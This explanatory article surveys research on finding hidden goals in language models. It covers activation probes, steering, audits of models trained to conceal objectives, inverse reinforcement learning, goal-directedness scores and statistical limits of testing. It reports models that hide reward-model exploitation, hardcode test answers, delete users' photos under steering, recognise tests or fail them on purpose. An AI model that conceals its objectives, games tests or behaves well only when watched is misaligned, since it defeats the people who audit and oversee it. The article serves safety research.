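Tests of behaviour can miss a goal that a model hides, or one that matters only in situations the tests don't cover. But if a goal affects a model's choices, something in the network must encode it. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand of them. Anyone with the model's parameters can record and change these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

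### Reading a utility from the activations

A *linear probe* is a formula that estimates some quantity from the activations. It multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

estimate = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

A computer finds the probe weights that give the best estimates on a set of examples, and the researcher then tests the probe on new examples.

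Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, as fitted from the model's forced choices. They then tested how well the probes' estimates predicted which of two outcomes the model would choose. Accuracy was near chance in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, even at the best layer, but close to that of the fitted utilities themselves in one with 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues call this direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

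However, probes for almost anything work better on larger models. A large model represents more clearly whether an outcome involves money, a death or a thousand deaths. A weighted sum of such facts could predict utilities well even if the network never computed the utilities themselves. The small model's result is also hard to interpret, because utilities fit weak models' choices poorly, leaving a probe little to predict.

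One control would be to train probes on the same three models for a property that should have no bearing on their preferences, such as how much news coverage an outcome would get. If those probes improved just as much with model size, the trend would not be specific to utilities. Another would be to predict GPT-4o's utilities from Llama's activations. If that worked as well as predicting Llama's own utilities, the probe would have found common knowledge about the outcomes rather than Llama's valuation of them.

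Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a related control. They fitted utilities to models' choices between tasks, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations on 4,000 of the tasks. On new tasks, the probes' predictions had a correlation with the utilities of 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. For comparison, they trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a text is about. This probe did worse, especially on topics it had not been trained on, which suggests that the models' activations contain more than a description of the task. But the encoder had only 8 billion parameters, so the larger models may just have described the tasks better.

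Changing the model's persona while keeping the task the same is a better test. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on average when Gemma answered as the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them when Gemma was prompted to be evil. The encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01 without reversing, so the wording of the conversation could explain some of the probe's change but probably not the reversal.

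These results also bear on whether a single objective lies behind all of a model's personas. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' utilities correlated at −0.15. The two personas therefore seem to share some machinery, though the probe explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that persisted under every persona, but they would not have detected an objective unrelated to their tasks.

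### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe can decode information that plays no part in a model's choices. The activations for a sentence about a horse probably reveal how long the sentence is, but that doesn't mean the model chooses horses for their sentence length. To find out whether the network uses a quantity, researchers change it and see whether the choices change. In *steering*, they add a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations,

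*x*′ = *x* + *cv*,

and let the model continue from there. The direction might be a probe's list of weights. As a control, they add a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model does.

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks while they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. When the change was 6 percent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 percent. Using a random direction instead had no effect.

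The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen, although Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's. Qwen may not use the direction its probe found when it chooses, or it may need a different kind of intervention because its architecture sends each token through only some parts of the network. Even in Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23 while the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a preference isn't necessarily the best layer for steering the model's choices.

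### Good and bad places

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered seven open-weight models along a direction that separates descriptions of pleasant states, such as contentment, from descriptions of unpleasant ones, such as dread. Each model first wrote, without steering, about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had the model reread its own text, and steered it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

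The wording was the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the results a model stores as it reads. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone and negative steering made it less likely. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

The effect was just as large when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. In the three models tested this way, steering Maya's visits had between 0.99 and 1.08 times the effect of steering the model's own. The models seem to have stored the steering as a fact about the zone, that it is a good or bad place for whoever is choosing, rather than as something they felt there themselves.

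Berg and Kaiser also compared four stages of training of OLMo 2 32B. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning, and close to full strength after preference optimisation. The direction itself hardly changed, so preference optimisation seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. The training was not intended to give OLMo preferences about imaginary zones, so the connection is probably a by-product. But the base model also barely responded when the text openly described one zone as nicer, so it may not have treated the question as a choice.

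In another experiment, OLMo could call a tool that removed any steering the researchers had applied. It did so on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, 21 percent under weaker negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent under random steering. It didn't apply positive steering to itself significantly more often than a model that had received none. Removing a bad state looks more like goal pursuit than picking a zone does. But the steered model could also read its own gloomy replies, so it might have removed the steering to fix its answers. Giving an unsteered model the same gloomy text would help separate these explanations.

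### The "pain" direction

*Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, Fortune, October 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers steered a version of Qwen 2.5 32B along a direction associated with pain and offered it a button that would relieve its pain but delete photos of the user's children. The model pressed the button 55 percent of the time. One could easily conclude that it wanted relief badly enough to harm someone.

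*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared activations for painful situations with those for fear, anger and other controls, and found a pain direction in all 25 models examined. Its button experiments used three Qwen models, first fine-tuned to stop denying that they could feel pain, and a button that paired a promise of relief with deletion. The results are evidence against the idea that the steered models pressed the button to get relief. When the promise of relief was removed and only the deletion remained, the 32B model pressed the button more often, 75 percent of the time. When relief carried no penalty, the steered model chose it 56 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the unsteered model.

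The table shows how often the 32B model chose the option named first.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
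| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Steering doesn't seem to have made the model prefer harm either. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts. It never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. Steering apparently made the model more likely to name the harmful button whichever question it was asked.

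A direction may also have different effects in normal use than when researchers steer it. Conversations in which a user insults or gaslights the model activate the pain direction without any steering. After such conversations, the model chose the button that only deletes photos in 0 of 560 trials. That button is an extreme option, so milder effects are possible. But the claim that a direction carries a model's goal requires evidence that natural variation in the direction also affects the model's choices.

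An agent with a real goal should also represent what it is trying to reach. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for such a representation in a model navigating a grid towards a target square. Probes could decode a rough map of the grid, the target's position and multi-step plans, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with these. The researchers knew what to train the probes to predict because they had assigned the goal, but nobody knows this for an objective that the designers did not choose.

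### Hiding an objective on purpose

Researchers can test a search method by training an objective into a model and having someone else look for it. They call such a model a *model organism*. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

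*AuditBench* repeats the exercise with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and an AI investigator in place of the human teams. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and then trained not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and submits ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with the most successful tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

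Tools that examine activations did less well. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, but with models trained more strongly not to confess, they were worse on average than conversation alone. The investigator sometimes failed to use evidence the tools had found. For example, in a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, one tool found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

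Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that were trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on models that were trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training against confessing.

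Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can narrow the search. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, have both versions read the same ordinary web text, and calculate for each possible next token

Δ = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning.

The method then lists the tokens that most often appear among the largest score increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher score even in text about other subjects. In a model trained to exploit 52 reward-model biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone suggesting what to look for. But it needs a version of the model from before the objective arose, and there may be no such version for a preference that began in pretraining.

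### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

Deliberately training an objective into a model can leave traces that an unplanned objective would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a single subject. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text revealed the subject. An AI investigator given this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. Commercial post-training covers thousands of subjects, so a preference that emerges from it is unlikely to leave such clear traces.

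The training used to plant an objective can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, one of which concerned baking cakes. They used the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Training that damages a model can therefore hide what an auditor would find in a healthy one, so a method may do better on natural objectives than its scores on planted ones suggest.

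The way these experiments are scored also makes unplanned objectives easy to miss. In experiments for *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted preferences, such as a liking for owls or for Fanta. In about a quarter of sessions it reported a bias in favour of nuclear power, which nobody had planted. The researchers treated this as a false alarm and counted only how often independent sessions found the same planted preference. That is sensible when the answer is known, but a leaning that nobody planted and that turns up in two differently trained models could also be an unchosen preference. Finding out would require asking many neutrally worded questions about energy and checking the original model too. *AuditBench* has the same difficulty, since its investigator might get no credit for correctly reporting a flaw that Llama had all along.

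Planted objectives are still useful for comparing tools and exposing weak ones. They are much less informative about how likely an auditor is to notice an unplanned objective, and a failed search is poor evidence that none exists. A closer test would use dispositions that nobody planted but that researchers have already measured. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied became more responsive to graders during ordinary reinforcement learning, and Gemma and Llama acquired their leanings towards "Love" and "Freedom" in pretraining. Auditors who didn't know of these results could try to find the dispositions from the networks alone, and researchers could then check their findings against the behavioural measurements.

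## How could goal pursuit be measured or bounded when the goal is unknown?

An auditor who doesn't know which goal to look for can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a goal that would explain a system's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and finds a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

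Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The main difficulty they found was that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, because all policies then earn the same reward. They suggested choosing the reward function that most separates the observed policy from its alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another of their rules of thumb, which favours rewards that are zero in most situations. Such rules don't show that the reward function they select is the right one.

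### Two rooms, five explanations

A simple example is a robot in a house with only a hall and a kitchen. Each minute it can stay where it is or cross to the other room. It always leaves the hall and always stays in the kitchen, so being in the kitchen seems to be its goal.

That explanation assumes the robot is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates an agent's reward function from its *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions. If we assume nothing about the planner, any reward function can explain any policy. At least five explanations fit the robot's behavior.

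| What the robot wants | How it picks its moves |
|---|---|
| To be in the kitchen | It makes the best move for that goal |
| To be in the hall | It makes the worst move for that goal |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It makes the best move for that goal |
| To avoid making those moves | It makes the worst move for that goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed habit |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The last three explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person, with human goals and human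 mistakes, is longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Observing the agent in more environments helps if the observer already knows how it plans. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when an agent chooses with a known kind of randomness, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments reveals its reward function up to a constant. Without that knowledge, no environment can separate the first two explanations in the table, because a robot that wants to be in the hall and always makes the worst move will avoid the hall in every house.

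Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that learn what people want in order to provide it, and such a machine would be disastrous if it got the goal backwards. An auditor mostly wants to predict what an AI will do, so the difference between the first two explanations matters less, because they predict the same behaviour everywhere. Explanations that agree in every test but differ later are more troublesome. If someone locks the door between the rooms and opens a longer way round, a robot whose goal is to be in the kitchen will take the longer way, while a robot with a fixed habit will keep pushing at the door. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point formally. It groups the reward functions that a method can't distinguish even with unlimited data, and argues that how much of this ambiguity is acceptable depends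 on the application.

The utility functions fitted to language models also depend on an assumption about the planner, which is that a model picks the option it values more, apart from some noise. The fits by Abels and colleagues, which allow for decision errors, predicted new choices better than fits that assumed perfect planning. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead estimates a probability for each possible objective, so an auditor can see how much ambiguity remains and on which prompts the inferred objective is unreliable. It successfully audited a language model trained to be less toxic, but the researchers already knew roughly what they should find.

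### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

One could also ask how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it has any goal at all. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), mathematicians have yet to define "goal" precisely enough for measurement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

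Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. For a single decision like this, MEG uses the same choice rule that Helzner fitted to GPT-4o: the probability P(*d*) of action *d* is proportional to e^(β*U*(*d*)), where *U* is the utility and β, like Helzner's α, is the agent's skill. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. MEG uses the β that best predicts the mouse's moves, and measures how much better the prediction is than a uniform guess:

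MEG = average of log P(*d*) − log(1 / number of actions).

The best β here is 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. The score is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The score measures how strong the evidence of goal pursuit is. After 20 moves, the behaviour of a mouse that went to the cheese 80 percent of the time would typically be about 47 times as probable if it was pursuing the cheese as if it was moving at random. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels the change. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

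### Searching a class of goals

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. If the class contains only utilities that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three to try, which correspond to wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For harder problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step. This search may miss the utility function with the highest score, so the result is a lower bound on that score.

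The score also depends on which class of utility functions is used. Consider a mouse that always turns left, regardless of where the cheese is. It gets the cheese half of the time, so utilities that depend only on the cheese predict its moves no better than chance, and it scores 0. If the class includes utilities that depend on where the mouse ends up, the same mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. Enlarging the class can never lower the score. If the class includes utilities over a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does, as with Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. But a class that leaves out the system's goal may give a strongly goal-directed system a score near 0.

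Even a sensible class of utility functions can give a misleading answer. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal region, which the researchers widened from one square to four. As the region grew, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Its score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and the search found a narrower goal, rewarding only those squares, that predicted its path better than the true one.

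*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Watching a tennis player win doesn't show whether she wanted only to win or to win by a wide margin, and no list of candidate goals is fine enough to settle every such question. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If so, a single score means little, but scores can still be compared when the class of candidate goals and the environment stay fixed, for example between snapshots of one AI model during training.

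A theorem in the MacDermott paper makes the choice of class somewhat easier. If an agent can affect A only through B, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards B as towards A. For example, an agent with plans for next week can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, so an auditor can look for signs of its goal in tomorrow's state. But the auditor must measure everything the agent could act through, which is feasible in a grid and much harder on the internet.

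The grid experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* show that what a test can detect depends heavily on what the tester thinks to include. The researchers told GPT-OSS 20B to reach a target square and, in some grids, added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers could see this pattern because they had put the key there, whereas a score based only on the target square would count these moves as errors.

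### Effort towards a goal the model was given

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them for goals stated in the prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

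One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings vary slightly. The researchers first test how accurately a model measures a block when that is its only task, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17.4, and the model's own 16.8. The model's towers are 1.8 centimetres taller than the random ones, and the simulated towers are 2.4 centimetres taller, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75.

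Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly general property of a model.

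Everitt and colleagues state that they don't measure how directed a model is towards any goal other than the one given in the task, including goals acquired in training. Such a goal might even lower the score, since a model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early. A high score shows that a model can keep working on a long task, which it would also need to do to pursue a goal of its own.

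### What a null result can rule out

A test that finds no sign of a goal can still put an upper limit on how strong the goal could be. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing contest, the 95 percent interval for the win rate with preferred outcomes reached 53.6 percent, or 3.6 points above chance. An appeal for effort raised the win rate to 26.8 points above chance, so the average effect of a preferred outcome, if any, was probably no more than about 13 percent as large.

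That limit applies to the average across the seven models. If one model had won 75 percent of its comparisons and the other six had shown no effect, the average would also have been 53.6 percent. The results for individual models make this unlikely, because each model had about 300 comparisons on each task and a win rate of 75 percent would have been obvious. Ruling out smaller effects would take many more comparisons, because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of their number. An interval one-fifth as wide would require about 210,000 pairs of texts instead of 8,400.

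For behaviour that never appears in testing, such as an agent copying its own weights, the calculation is simpler. If the behaviour occurs at rate *r*, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With a rate of 0.3 percent and 1,000 trials, this is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05.

If the true rate were above about 0.3 percent, the test would have produced at least one case more than 95 percent of the time, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. In general, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* trials produce no cases. For example, Tagliabue and colleagues saw no model press the delete button in 560 trials after abusive conversations, which gives a limit of about 0.5 percent.

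A limit of 0.3 percent still allows up to 3,000 cases a day in a system that handles a million conversations a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials. If the grader misses half of all cases, the 0.3 percent limit doubles to 0.6 percent.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs ten prompts 100 times each has 1,000 answers but only ten situations. If the behaviour always occurs in some situations and never in others, not seeing it in ten situations only shows that fewer than about 26 percent of situations produce it.

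### When the limits fail

These limits apply to situations like the ones tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that an internal model of the world guides its behaviour. The bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so better analysis of the same observations can't improve on them. *Math for AI safety* mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. Testing each agent alone would not have covered that situation.

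A test can miss a rare trigger even if it draws its prompts at random from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves on a certain kind of prompt, which makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts it receives. A thousand random prompts have about a 1 percent chance of including one, but a service that handles ten million prompts a day will receive about 100. The 0.3 percent limit is correct in this case, but it doesn't measure how much harm each of the 100 could do. Testers can search for triggers deliberately, as auditors do with planted objectives, but they need some idea of what would trigger the misbehavior. The worst triggers may also be situations that a tester can't safely create, such as real control over a company's servers.

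The most serious problem is a model that recognises tests. If it behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, only the tests it fails to recognise are informative. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of them. Then only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials are useful, and the limit rises from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. This is plausible, since one of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested concluded that a preference stated in its prompt was a trap. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a model with a hidden goal could also fail a test on purpose if failing served that goal. A poor result on a test of dangerous abilities therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe.

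To correct for this, a tester would need to know how often the model recognises tests. The model's written reasoning gives only a minimum estimate, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Replaying real tasks with real tool outputs would make tests harder to recognise. Testers could check whether the replays are realistic enough by comparing the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour in actual use, at least for behaviour common enough to measure.

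### Rewriting preferences without knowing the goal

Developers could also try to replace a model's preferences rather than measure them. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility control*. They tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, using the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly.

The researchers wrote 12,746 forced-choice questions about 373 outcomes. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six American citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from census data, and voted as each one. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on four fifths of the questions so that its probabilities of answering "A" and "B" matched the split of the votes. The training also penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

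On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its preferences about American policies also moved away from the cluster of most other models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as significant generalisation, but they apparently split the data only by question, not by outcome. Each outcome would then have appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could have done well on the test by learning roughly how popular each outcome was. Testing it on outcomes left out of training would show whether it had learned anything broader.

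It is also unclear whose preferences the model learned. Six votes are a noisy sample. If 60 percent of the population favours an option, a random group of six will favour the other option 18 percent of the time and tie 28 percent of the time. The simulated citizens also voted without deliberating, which is the purpose of a real assembly. The prompt told the larger model not to assume that Democrats hold far-left views or that Republicans hold moderate ones. That instruction would push the votes to the right, so the reduction in political bias may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

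The experiment does not show whether the training changed anything except answers to this kind of question. The researchers checked how often the model's answers to open-ended questions matched its highest-ranked option, and this fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. They describe the match as mostly preserved, but the new preferences predicted the model's open-ended answers somewhat less well than the old ones had. A model can give the assembly's answers because it now has those preferences, or because it has learned what to say when offered options A and B. The training data fit both explanations equally well, much as the robot's moves fit several goals. Measuring the model's donation advice and its persistence on real tasks, before and after the training, would help distinguish between these explanations.
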